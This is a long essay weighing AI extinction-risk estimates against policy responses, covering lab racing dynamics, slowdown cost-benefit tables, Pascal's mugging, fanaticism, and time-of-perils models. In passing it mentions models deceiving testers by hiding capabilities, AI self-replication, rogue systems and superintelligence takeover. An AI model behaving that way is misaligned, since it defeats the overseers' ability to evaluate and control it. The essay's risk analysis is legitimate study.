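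The leaders of every company can reason this way, and if they all do, nobody stops. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, similarly wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Häggström compares such companies to players who always defect in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does. He points out that people who distrusted DeepMind helped start OpenAI, and that people who distrusted OpenAI then started Anthropic and xAI. Each new company was supposed to make the race safer, but it also added a competitor. He suspects that overconfidence about solving alignment in time also plays a part, and he insists that explaining the companies' behavior does not excuse it.

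A joint slowdown would avoid the dilemma, and many people in the industry say they want one. In July 2026, employees of the leading companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The letter had more than 1,100 signatories according to another Fortune article (2026), and more than 1,300 according to Nolan. In September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, favored both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every company. Yet OpenAI had begun training a significantly more powerful model on August 28. His position is consistent with that training if he wants OpenAI to slow down only when its rivals do, but then his support for a slowdown changes little until governments act. Benton adds that companies would currently risk antitrust liability if they agreed to restrain themselves together.

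### Risking other people's lives

These calculations are about which choice leads to the lowest risk. Häggström, a mathematician, asks whether developers have the right to impose the risk at all. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. AI developers, unlike the driver, don't ask the people they put at risk. A new AI model could do far more good than saving five minutes, but it could also kill eight billion people, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability.

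Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists studied whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, but wrote in their report that further work on the question was "highly desirable". The project went ahead anyway. Häggström sees a similarity to OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which the company judged the model "probably not yet capable" of replicating itself and gathering resources, and added that the risks needed more research.

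Getting consent from all of humanity is difficult. Giving every person a veto would stop every large project, but without vetoes some people have to live with a risk they refused. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. But voters in one country can't consent for everyone else.

He does not demand zero risk. He would not worry about a 10⁻³⁰ chance that a new model ends civilization, because he thinks he is more likely to set off a global catastrophe whenever he crosses a street. By that reasoning, Bengio's statement that "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable" would, taken literally, also forbid crossing the street.

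Anyone who accepts some risk of extinction from AI needs a limit. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this limit a person's "Faust parameter" and sets his own at 2%. He would not stop AI development over a smaller risk, because humanity faces other threats that AI might help it survive. Häggström doesn't name his own limit, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts at 10% or more. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

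Häggström also warns against applying a limit like 2% to each new model separately. The chance of catastrophe after n releases would be

1 − 0.98ⁿ,

which passes 50% at the 35th release. This assumes that every release is a new gamble with the same odds. If the main uncertainty is whether current safety methods work at all, each release that goes well is some evidence that they do, and the next similar model adds less than 2%. A much more capable model could still be a new gamble.

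### What 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50% would support

A probability supports a measure only when combined with the measure's effect and downsides. The table uses a simple calculation to show what share of the risk each of four measures would have to remove to be worthwhile. The calculation counts only people alive today and assumes that advanced AI would halve annual deaths. As in the previous section, each year of delay then means about 30 million more deaths, equivalent to about 0.4 percentage points of extinction risk. Research doesn't delay AI, so only its monetary cost has to be justified. To weigh that cost, the table uses the value the US government puts on the lives of its own population.

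| Risk of extinction within ten years | $1 billion of research | Mandatory testing that delays AI by a month | Slowdown that delays AI by a year | Ten-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 33% | Not worthwhile | Not worthwhile |
| 1% | 0.002% | 3.3% | 40% | Not worthwhile |
| 10% | 0.0002% | 0.33% | 4% | 40% |
| 50% | 0.00004% | 0.07% | 0.8% | 8% |

If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, research is easily worth paying for if it works at all, but a slowdown would cause more deaths than the danger would. At 1%, there is a good case for mandatory testing, but a one-year slowdown would have to remove 40% of the risk to be justified, which seems a lot to expect from a single year. At 10%, the same slowdown would have to remove only 4% of the risk, and at 50%, even a ten-year halt would be justified if it removed a fairly small share.

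The thresholds for delay depend heavily on how many lives AI would save. If AI reduced deaths by 5% instead of 50%, each year of delay would result in a tenth as many avoidable deaths. A ten-year halt would then be worthwhile if it removed 40% of a 1% risk or 4% of a 10% risk.

Whether the measures would work is a separate matter. Häggström doubts that testing can remove much of the risk from the most capable models. Testers can't try every situation a model will meet, and a model that can deceive them may hide what it can do. They also have to run a model inside the company before they know whether that is safe. A halt could also fail. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, but an American ban might remove no risk if it only moved the work to other countries.

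In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner consider a benevolent planner who acts for all of humanity and must decide how much risk from AI to accept in exchange for explosive economic growth. A planner with a realistic aversion to risk would pay heavily to avoid a small chance of extinction, and might prefer not to develop the technology at all if nobody could eliminate the risk.

That result depends on there being a limit to how much wealth can improve a life. In a simplified version, suppose that unlimited wealth would make life at most B times as good as it is now, and that extinction has a value of zero. The planner should accept a one-time risk p only if

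(1 − p) × B > 1, or p < 1 − 1/B.

The planner should accept a risk of up to 4.8% if B is 1.05, and up to 33% if B is 1.5. If more wealth improves life without limit, a large enough fortune could justify any risk short of certain extinction. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge this exception but consider it unrealistic, and even in that case their planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk.

No planner like Growiec and Prettner's exists. A company's owners would receive much of the profit from a successful AI system, while nearly all the people it might kill would be strangers to them. The company could therefore go ahead where the planner would stop, even if both used the same probability of catastrophe.

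### Measures that suit every estimate

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan prefer measures that don't require choosing a row in such a table. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, from November 2026, they urge governments to reform institutions and call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. Kapoor and Narayanan had argued in 2024 for policies compatible with a range of estimates.

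People who put the risk at 0.1% and people who put it at 50% could both support monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, as Shulman and Thornley recommend, because it would help against natural pandemics even if AI never helped anyone make a virus. They could also support Benton's proposal that companies report accidents and near misses, which would cost little and might show which estimates are closer to the truth.

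Critics reply that a measure can be worthwhile at every probability and still be far too weak if the risk is high. Suppose a package of resilience measures costs almost nothing and removes a fifth of the risk. Many people would be content to do nothing more if it lowered the risk from 0.1% to 0.08%, but hardly anyone would think it was enough if it lowered the risk from 50% to 40%.

The package might also remove a smaller share of the risk in the worst cases. Resilience mostly means limiting damage and recovering from it. Better hospitals and more secure software would help a lot in a pandemic or a cyberattack, but perhaps very little against a superintelligence that already controlled them. Yet many of the people with the highest estimates expect a takeover from which nobody could recover. Growiec and Prettner argue that a takeover would be irreversible, so people have to get alignment right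 on "the first critical try".

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on what AI can do. If they are right, society should have time to notice and respond to failures. But that is also a forecast, and someone who expects AI to improve itself within months will not share it. Relying on resilience alone therefore makes sense only if a sudden takeover is unlikely.

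A government that is unsure could adopt the cheap measures now and also prepare to slow AI development later, as the signatories of the July letter asked. Preparing costs much less than slowing down, so it can be worthwhile even if the estimated probability of catastrophe is fairly low. The government would still have to decide how much evidence of danger would justify slowing development, and whether that evidence would come in time. Benton is optimistic that engineers can build the necessary tools, but thinks political will and legal protection for companies that agree to hold back are missing.

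## Can a tiny probability of losing a vast future justify safety work?

People who also count future generations can still argue for safety work when the estimated risk is very small. Critics doubt that the future will be as large as this argument assumes, and some also doubt that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit is a good reason to act.

### Bostrom's numbers

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed that it has 10¹³ stars, that each could power computers performing 10⁴² operations a second, and that 10¹⁷ operations a second are enough to simulate a human brain. The number of minds that could exist at once is then

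10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸.

Each century of delay in settling the supercluster therefore loses about 10³⁸ possible lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, Bostrom gave another estimate, which assumes 10 billion biological people around each star. The loss is then over 10¹³ possible lives a second.

Bostrom concluded from these figures that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk far ahead of developing technology quickly. Extinction would lose us the whole future, rather than just the years of a delay. If a settled supercluster would last a billion years, raising the chance of settling it by one percentage point is worth as much as settling it 10 million years sooner, and no realistic delay is that long.

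In a 2013 paper, Bostrom estimated that a technologically mature civilization could support at least 10⁵² lives. Even if this estimate had only a 1% chance of being right, he wrote, lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. That is 10²⁰ lives, but his numbers actually give

10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰.

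An error by a factor of ten billion would ruin almost any other estimate. Here it makes no difference to the conclusion.

Bostrom's argument can also work for someone who cares only about people alive today. In 2003 he calculated that sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them, a harm he thought comparable to that from poverty and disease. But he also gave at least a 1% chance that medical advances would let some of them live long enough to benefit from settling space. If extra years and abilities keep their value however many a person gains, the expected benefit to those people is astronomical too.

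### Strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the view that in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are close to the best for the far future and do much more good there than in the near future. Their main estimate of the number of future people is 10²⁴, far below Bostrom's. They also give a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a "restricted" one of 10¹⁴, which assumes that humanity stays on Earth and lasts about a million years, like a typical mammal species.

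They consider even 10²⁴ cautious, because the largest scenario accounts for most of the expected number of future lives. They estimate that 10³⁶ biological humans could eventually live across the Milky Way. Someone who gives this scenario a 0.01% chance should put the expected number of future lives at 10³² or more, whatever they think of the other scenarios.

Most actions have effects that fade or become unpredictable within decades. Greaves and MacAskill argue that people could still deliberately help those living a million years from now if they can change the chance of the world entering a state that lasts. Extinction is permanent, and rule by a superintelligence might be too, since software can copy itself and doesn't age.

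Greaves and MacAskill estimate that malaria nets save 0.025 lives per $100, and they compare this with several ways of reducing risk. The table shows the expected number of lives per $100 for each.

| $100 spent on | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
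| Malaria nets (near-term lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The AI row uses their estimate that spending $1 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000. With the restricted population, only AI safety does better than malaria nets, and its row has the least evidence.

*A case against strong longtermism* points out that the view is distinctive because it justifies paying a lot for very small reductions in risk. With 10²⁴ future lives, $100 does more good than nets if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than

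0.025 / 10²⁴ = 2.5 × 10⁻²⁶.

Nobody could detect a change that small, or show that the $100 had not raised the risk by the same amount instead.

### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, invented Pascal's mugging to show what can go wrong with this sort of calculation. A stranger claims to have powers from outside our universe and threatens to kill an unimaginable number of people unless you hand over money. In Bostrom's version, a mugger promises the philosopher Blaise Pascal a quintillion (10¹⁸) days of happiness in exchange for his wallet. If Pascal thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion (10¹⁵) that the mugger will keep the promise, the expected gain is 1,000 happy days, which is surely worth more than a wallet. If Pascal thinks the chance is lower, the mugger can make up for it by promising more days.

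Bigger promises are less believable, but Yudkowsky's point was that a standard way of assigning probabilities doesn't lower them fast enough to offset the larger stakes. That method halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit of information needed to describe it, so 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely. But a short description can name a gigantic number. In one mathematical notation, 3↑↑3 means 3 to the power of 3³, or about 7.6 trillion. Changing the last 3 to a 4 gives 3 to the power of 7.6 trillion, a number with 3.6 trillion digits. The longer description lowers the probability only a little, while the number of lives at stake grows enormously. Someone who maximized expected value would then base every decision on the wildest stories, even if no mugger were there to tell them.

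Expected value can also fail to exist. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, uses the example of the Pasadena game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the payoff is 2ⁿ/n, which the player wins if n is odd and loses if n is even. Multiplying each payoff by its probability, 1/2ⁿ, gives

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

Adding these terms in a different order can give any total, so the game has no expected value. Wilkinson argues that, given our evidence, the total value of the future plausibly has no expected value either. If so, we can't use expected value to rank safety work above doing nothing, or any action above any other. He thinks we could still compare actions using a stronger theory, but it would have to involve more than multiplying probabilities by values.

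Yudkowsky does not regard safety work as a case of Pascal's mugging. His puzzle requires numbers far larger than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, and he regrets that people now use the name for any charitable appeal with high stakes. He also rejects arguments for reducing existential risk that multiply tiny probabilities by vast payoffs. He reasons that if one project has only a tiny chance of saving the world, another should have a better chance.

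### Ignoring very small probabilities

One way to deal with the mugger is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. The philosopher David Thorstad lists several proposed thresholds in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025). The Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century mathematician, put the threshold at around 1 in 100,000, and the mathematician Émile Borel put it at 1 in a million. Bradley Monton, who defends the approach in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, chose 1 in 2 quadrillion.

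These thresholds lead to very different conclusions about safety work. If $1 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, that reduction is right at Condorcet's threshold and above Borel's. A $10,000 donation with a proportional effect lowers the risk by 1 in 10 billion, which both men would ignore. By Monton's standard, even a five-cent donation would count. The astronomical payoff requires both that the donation prevent the catastrophe and that the future be vast. If the probability of a vast future is 0.01%, the $10,000 donation has a 1 in 100 trillion chance of securing the payoff, which is still above Monton's threshold.

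A simple threshold also gives absurd results in ordinary cases. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars from −1 to 10 million, with each number equally likely. The average prize is about $5 million, but each prize has a probability below 1 in a million. Someone who applied Borel's threshold to each prize would ignore all of them and see no reason to play. Pruss is sympathetic to the general idea of discounting small probabilities and offers an amended version.

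Thresholds also make decisions depend on how people describe a danger. A 1 in 500,000 risk of extinction is above Borel's threshold, but if an analyst divides it into ten scenarios of 1 in 5 million each, all ten fall below the threshold and are ignored. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) raises this objection and adds that anyone who ignores small risks has no reason to prefer a much smaller risk to a small one.

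### Limits on value

Another response is to limit how much any outcome can be worth. Suppose nothing can be worth more than saving 8 trillion lives, a thousand times the present population. Then a one-in-a-quadrillion chance is never worth more than 0.008 lives, whatever the mugger promises. With the same limit, reducing extinction risk by 1 in 100,000 could still be worth up to 80 million lives. Such a limit can justify refusing the mugger while leaving a strong case for safety work, as long as the work reduces the risk by enough.

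Limiting how much value an outcome can have causes problems near the limit. A civilization that had nearly reached it would have almost no reason to seek a better future, and would refuse even a slightly higher risk in exchange for an enormous improvement. How close we are to the limit may also depend on how many people have already lived, or are living in galaxies we will never reach, so a donor might need to study ancient history before deciding whether to support a search for asteroids.

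### Skepticism toward large claims

Someone can also keep expected value but become more skeptical as the claimed benefits grow. Holden Karnofsky proposed treating an estimate of a project's benefits as evidence, to be weighed against what projects usually achieve. In a simple version, a donor's initial expectations follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The donor then sees an estimate, X, whose error also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of s. Bayes' theorem gives an adjusted estimate of

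X / (1 + s²).

An estimate of 10 with an error of 1 shrinks to 5. But if the error is as large as the estimate, as it may be for a guess, 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and 1,000 to 0.001. Past a certain point, a larger unsupported claim therefore counts for less than a smaller one. A mugger's promise ends up counting for almost nothing, while astronomers' estimate from years of observations shrinks much less.

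The result depends on assuming a bell curve, which makes extreme benefits almost impossible from the start. If the donor thinks that a few projects achieve thousands of times more than most, large estimates shrink much less. Karnofsky later made AI safety a priority at Open Philanthropy, so he evidently didn't think this kind of adjustment ruled it out.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a penalty based on how many people someone claims to influence. If one person holds the fate of N others, at most about one person in N can be in that position, so before any evidence, your chance of being that person is only about 1/N. The expected number of people you could save is then N × 1/N, or about 1, no matter how large a number the mugger names.

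This "leverage penalty" also applies to longtermism. If 10²⁴ future lives depend on the 8 billion people alive now, the penalty is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁵. We have evidence that our position is unusual, since humanity is still confined to one planet and is beginning to build powerful AI. Yudkowsky argues that anyone alive at such a time should expect many opportunities to affect a vast future. It is unclear whether this evidence is strong enough to overcome the penalty. The same evidence could also mean that the future is smaller than longtermists think, or that we have less influence over it.

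### The case for accepting fanaticism

Some philosophers conclude that every way of avoiding fanaticism is worse than accepting it. Greaves and MacAskill illustrate what accepting it involves with a choice between saving 1,000 lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The second option saves a million lives in expectation, but someone who chooses it will almost certainly let 1,000 people die and save no one.

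Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why it is hard to reject the second option without trouble elsewhere. Imagine starting with the certainty of saving 1,000 lives. At each step, you may exchange your current gamble for one that would save ten times as many people but is 1% less likely to succeed. Each exchange looks like an improvement. After 2,300 of them, the probability of success is

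0.99²³⁰⁰ ≈ 1 in 11 billion.

If you accept every exchange, you give up 1,000 certain lives for almost no chance of saving anyone. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness. If you refuse at some point, you turn down a huge increase in the payoff to avoid a tiny drop in probability, which they call timidity. If the probabilities get small enough, a timid person has to refuse some exchange even when it multiplies the payoff by a billion. You could instead say that each gamble is better than the one before, yet the last is not better than the first. That means giving up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

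Greaves and MacAskill tentatively still rely on expected value because they trust their judgment about what society should do more than their intuitions about tiny probabilities. But they consider fanaticism one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

### Is one in a thousand too small?

Gregory Lewis argues that most safety work doesn't raise this problem. He has heard people worry that they are falling for Pascal's wager because they put the risk they work on at only 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. Lewis replies that a risk ten times smaller is ten times less valuable to prevent, other things being equal, but that this is no reason to ignore it, because people routinely take precautions against dangers as unlikely as one in a million.

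Engine failure causes a fatal airliner crash on fewer than one in a million flights, but airlines still train pilots to land with an engine out, and nobody considers the training unreasonable. Lewis also points to astronomers who search for asteroids that could devastate the planet, although the chance of such an impact in a century is between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million.

His example of voting shows how a small probability can be worth acting on when many people benefit. By one estimate, the chance of casting the deciding vote is between 1 and 10 divided by the number of voters, depending on how close the election is. In an election with 50 million voters, that might be 1 in 10 million. If the better party's victory would be worth $200 to each of 100 million people, the expected benefit of a vote is

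0.0000001 × $200 × 100,000,000 = $2,000.

Lewis thinks a probability of 1 in 10 billion, the effect of the $10,000 donation in the earlier example, could reasonably count as Pascalian. But any precaution looks negligible if someone divides it into small enough parts. Looking both ways at a single road crossing prevents almost no injuries, though the habit prevents many more over a lifetime.

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* uses the same point to challenge Greaves and MacAskill, who also compare safety work with everyday precautions. They note that a cyclist's helmet guards against a risk of about one in a million on a 35-mile ride, as does a seat belt on a 500-mile drive. But the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, and people may be deciding to wear a seat belt on every trip rather than weighing each trip separately. Donors could similarly judge the whole effort they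 are joining. This helps the case for safety work if the effort has a fair chance of making a difference, but not if its combined chance is also minute.

One of Lewis's readers suggested that a tiny probability is Pascalian only if little evidence supports it, which may be true of estimates for AI but not for asteroids. Lewis prefers to lower a poorly supported estimate, perhaps by several orders of magnitude, and then treat the new estimate like any other probability.

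### Why high risk makes the future smaller

Even someone who accepts expected value may have no reason to think that safety work has an astronomical payoff. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* starts from a simple model, which he credits to Toby Ord, in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and every century brings the same probability of extinction, r. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

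v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v × (1 − r)/r.

The future is worth 999 centuries like the present one if the risk is 0.1% per century, but only four if the risk is 20% per century.

Suppose a project reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f) × r, and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v for this century plus v × (1 − r)/r for the later ones, which adds up to v/r. The value of the project is therefore

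f × r × v/r = f × v.

Halving the risk this century is worth half a century's worth of value whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%, because the starting level cancels out of the calculation. Even eliminating the risk for the whole century would add only one century's worth of value, because the risk returns in full in the next.

If a project lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is higher. A one-point reduction is worth half a century when the risk is 2%, but only a twentieth of a century when it is 20%.

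The model still supports some safety work when applied to Greaves and MacAskill's numbers. With 10 billion lives per century and a total risk of 20%, lowering the risk by 1 in 100,000 is worth 500,000 lives. If that costs $1 billion, each life costs $2,000, about half their figure for malaria nets. But with their main population estimate, the same reduction is worth 10¹⁹ lives, or 20 trillion times as many. Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk may be quite valuable, and denies only that people who think the risk is high can easily claim an astronomical value for reducing it.

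He considers several ways to defend the larger claim. One is that a project might lower the risk in every future century, not just in a single century. If the risk is 20% per century, permanently cutting it by a tenth is worth five-ninths of a century, and permanently cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries.

Later centuries might also be more valuable than ours. If their value grows with the square of the number of centuries elapsed, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 50,000 times as much as the present century when the risk is 0.2%, but only 4.5 times as much when it is 20%. With cubic growth, which might happen if people settled space in all directions, the figures are about 75 million and 60. A more valuable future therefore strengthens the argument for safety work, but much more for people who think the risk is low.

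### The time of perils

For a high risk now and an astronomical payoff to go together, the risk has to fall. The hypothesis that it will soon become very low and stay there is called the time of perils, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. Suppose the high risk, r, lasts for N centuries, including this one. Nearly all the value of reducing this century's risk then comes from a better chance of reaching the safe period:

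f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × value of the safe period.

Thorstad calculated the value of reducing a 20% risk by a tenth this century. The table gives his results in present centuries.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3 | 0.1 |

If the danger ends with this century, N is 1 and the middle term disappears. The value is then f × r, the difference made, times the value of the safe period, so a higher risk makes the same percentage reduction more valuable. If the danger lasts longer, a high risk also makes humanity less likely to survive the remaining dangerous centuries. For a given N, this part of the value is greatest when r is 1/N, which is 50% for two dangerous centuries and 10% for ten.

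Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the cost-benefit analysis for governments, expects the danger to last a few centuries at most. EA Forum's *Time of perils* lists the reasons he gave in 2022. Wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters, and cheap detectors, barriers and sterilization would stop engineered diseases. Countries outside a nuclear war could survive the resulting winter. Local production would let economies recover from disruption, and settlements in space would survive disasters on Earth. AI systems that do what people intend could stop those that don't, and could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

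Shulman was replying to *The discount rate is not zero*, which argues that danger will continue because old threats remain, people keep inventing new ones, and dangerous technology becomes available to more people. The essay puts humanity's expected remaining lifespan at about 8,200 years. Another reader asked how well-behaved AI could reliably stop every rogue system, and thought the risk from rogue systems alone might be 1% to 5% per century. Shulman answered that a rogue AI would find the available resources already in use and would be vastly outnumbered by AI systems enforcing the law.

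He put the remaining risk at about 1 in a million per century, except for the chance that we are living in a computer simulation and someone switches it off. He considers this a good reason not to say that the future is 50 orders of magnitude more important than the present.

Shulman's argument doesn't require certainty that the risk will fall. Suppose the risk is 20% this century, with a 50% chance that it then drops to 1 in a million per century and a 50% chance that it stays at 20% forever. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% adds an expected 20,000 centuries in the first case and a tenth of a century in the second, for an average of about 10,000. Nearly all of that value comes from the possibility that the risk becomes very low, which a calculation using the average risk of about 10% for every later century would miss.

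*Extinction risk and longtermism* makes a similar objection to assuming a constant risk. A British government review of climate economics used a 0.1% chance of extinction per year, which seems reasonable for a century. If that rate continued, humanity would have less than a one in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. Such a low estimate would be justified only if we knew that the risk would never change.

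Thorstad finds the main arguments for a rapid fall in risk unconvincing. He thinks Sagan and Ord, who hope that humanity will become wiser, say too little about how this would happen or how much it would reduce risk. Greater unity, for instance, might lead people to care about everyone's safety instead of only their own country's. He argues that many countries already have at least 5% of the world's population, so uniting them could make safety at most about 20 times as important to a government, whereas the risk would have to fall by a factor of far more than 20.

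Leopold Aschenbrenner has a more detailed argument. In his model, people become rich enough to value safety more than extra consumption, and their spending on safety eventually pushes existential risk toward zero. Thorstad objects that the danger from AI and engineered diseases comes mainly from new technology, not from consumption. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system that can deflect an asteroid away from Earth can also deflect one toward it. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, which they have not done so far.

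Settling space would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes over the next century at only 1 in 10,000, compared with a total existential risk of 1 in 6. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a superintelligence able to take control of Earth.

Thorstad does not address the argument that AI itself will end the time of perils, because he considers it too large a subject for the paper. That leaves out an important part of Shulman's case, the one most relevant to AI safety. If aligned AI could protect humanity from later dangers, the dangerous period might last decades instead of centuries. In his 2025 essay, Thorstad points out that the hypothesis still requires the risk to be high now, fall within a few centuries by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude, and then stay low for a million years or more without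 exception. He wants arguments for giving all of this together even a 1% chance.

The value of safety work also depends on whether it prevents a catastrophe or only postpones it. One reader of *The discount rate is not zero* calculated that delaying the extinction of 10 billion people by one second adds 317 years of human life in total. If safety work stopped a takeover in 2030 but left people just as vulnerable in 2040, it would gain them ten years, and the rest of the future would still depend on how they used that time.

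## Do advocates shift between high and low probabilities?

Critics sometimes complain that advocates of AI safety work tell people who doubt arguments based on a vast future that catastrophe is likely, then tell people who doubt this that even a tiny chance is enough to justify the work. No evidence about the risk could refute an advocate who argued this way. The complaint covers several accusations, and the evidence for each is different. Critics may mean that advocates switch arguments when challenged, that they raised their estimates once the low-probability argument became unpopular, that they make up a small probability where they have no evidence, or that they cite the size of the risk when someone asks how much their work reduces it.

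### Switching arguments under challenge

Robert Wiblin wrote his 2015 example, in which each researcher has about a 1 in 17,000 chance of making the difference, to stop critics from dismissing safety work as a Pascal's mugging. Some readers replied that the label fit the argument they kept hearing. One said that most of the arguments they came across for reducing existential risk were in Nick Bostrom's style, and asked how else anyone could respond to those. Another pointed to a then-recent New Yorker profile of Bostrom, which repeated the calculation about lowering the risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percent.

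One defender reported that Bostrom denied having put it that way to the journalist, but a reader traced the passage to one of Bostrom's own papers. Defenders then said that people had other, better reasons for doing the work, and that critics should answer the strongest argument before dismissing the work. A frustrated critic observed that any group can present its main argument and, when someone rebuts it, say that the rebuttal doesn't address its other arguments.

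A defender also described the opposite move, calling the low-probability argument "a fallback position" for use against someone who thinks the work will almost certainly fail. In the same comment, the defender advised against using it and urged advocates to argue instead that they can probably solve the problem.

The exchange doesn't show any one person changing position to escape an objection. Wiblin had argued from substantial probabilities from the start, Bostrom had published the astronomical calculation, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, according to one participant, had rejected that kind of argument in talks. But the critics had reason to feel that the argument kept changing, because outsiders can easily get that impression when members of a movement have different reasons for the same conclusion.

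In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, the blogger Ozy Brennan describes asking people who work in AI safety how likely human extinction is in the next decade, while working on a magazine article. They gave answers such as 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%. None of them argued from a tiny chance of saving septillions of future people. These were informal conversations, not a survey, but they suggest that people who work in AI safety tend to rely on different arguments from those who defend longtermism in theory.

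At least one writer, the blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, uses both high and low probabilities. In *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager*, the blogger complains that critics apply the label "Pascal's wager" even to risks of 10%. Elsewhere, the blogger calculates that lowering existential risk by 1 in 10²⁰ would create 10²⁸ extra lives. Someone can consistently believe both arguments if they accept fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough benefit can outweigh a certain smaller one.

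Bostrom used both a high and a low probability more than a decade before the 2015 exchange. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he wrote that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%, and then added that even a probability of about 1% would merit very serious attention because so much is at stake. He repeated the 25% figure in *Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?* (2006) and again said that 5% or 1% would be enough. Both essays covered every kind of existential risk, not only AI. Bostrom gave both figures before anyone had objected to the higher one, so he did not introduce the lower one in response to objections.

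### Did estimates rise when the argument failed?

Another accusation covers the whole field. A commenter on a forum for effective altruists recalled that many people had dismissed longtermism as "a kind of mathematical blackmail", and said that estimates of p(doom) tended to rise afterward. In this account, advocates found that tiny probabilities did not persuade people, so they began to say the probability was not tiny.

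Advocates did change their emphasis, sometimes deliberately. In 2022, for example, Neel Nanda proposed introducing newcomers to the risk without the philosophy. But people can choose a different argument without changing what they believe, so the accusation depends on whether their probability estimates rose.

High estimates are older than the backlash against longtermism. In a 2006 essay, Bostrom cited two estimates besides his own 25%. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of extinction over the next 500 years above 30%, and the astronomer Martin Rees gave civilization no better than even odds of surviving the century. Bostrom added that people who believe the risk is large may be more likely to publish books about it.

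Estimates by AI researchers in general hardly changed in the AI Impacts surveys. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed the same from 2016 to 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean rose from 15.7% to 16.2% on the question about AI advances causing extinction or severe disempowerment, and fell from 20.5% to 19.4% on the question about losing control of AI.

Most of those researchers aren't advocates, however, and the evidence about safety specialists is too patchy to show a trend. The median was 10% in one 2021 survey, 30% in the other, and 25% at the 2026 summit, but the respondents and the question were different each time. Testing the accusation would require asking the same specialists the same question over many years, and nobody seems to have done that.

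If the specialists' estimates did rise, progress in AI could explain it, as the commenter acknowledged. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely if progress is rapid as if it is slow. They also attributed more than twice as large a share of all catastrophic risk to AI in the rapid scenario. Someone who expected slow progress in 2020 and expects rapid progress now could therefore multiply their estimate by five without changing their mind about anything else.

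If AI progress is raising estimates, they should rise most for near deadlines, and the same people should also expect AGI sooner. If advocates are raising their estimates to be more persuasive, the estimates should rise after criticism even when AI is improving slowly. But the two explanations are hard to separate because Nanda's proposal and the release of ChatGPT both came in 2022.

For the same reason, a suspicious observer would learn very little from a rise in the estimates. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 20% chance that advocates adjust their numbers to suit the argument. The observer also thinks there is a 95% chance that such advocates would have raised their estimates in these years, and an 80% chance that honest ones would have. Learning that the estimates rose increases the observer's suspicion only from 20% to 23%.

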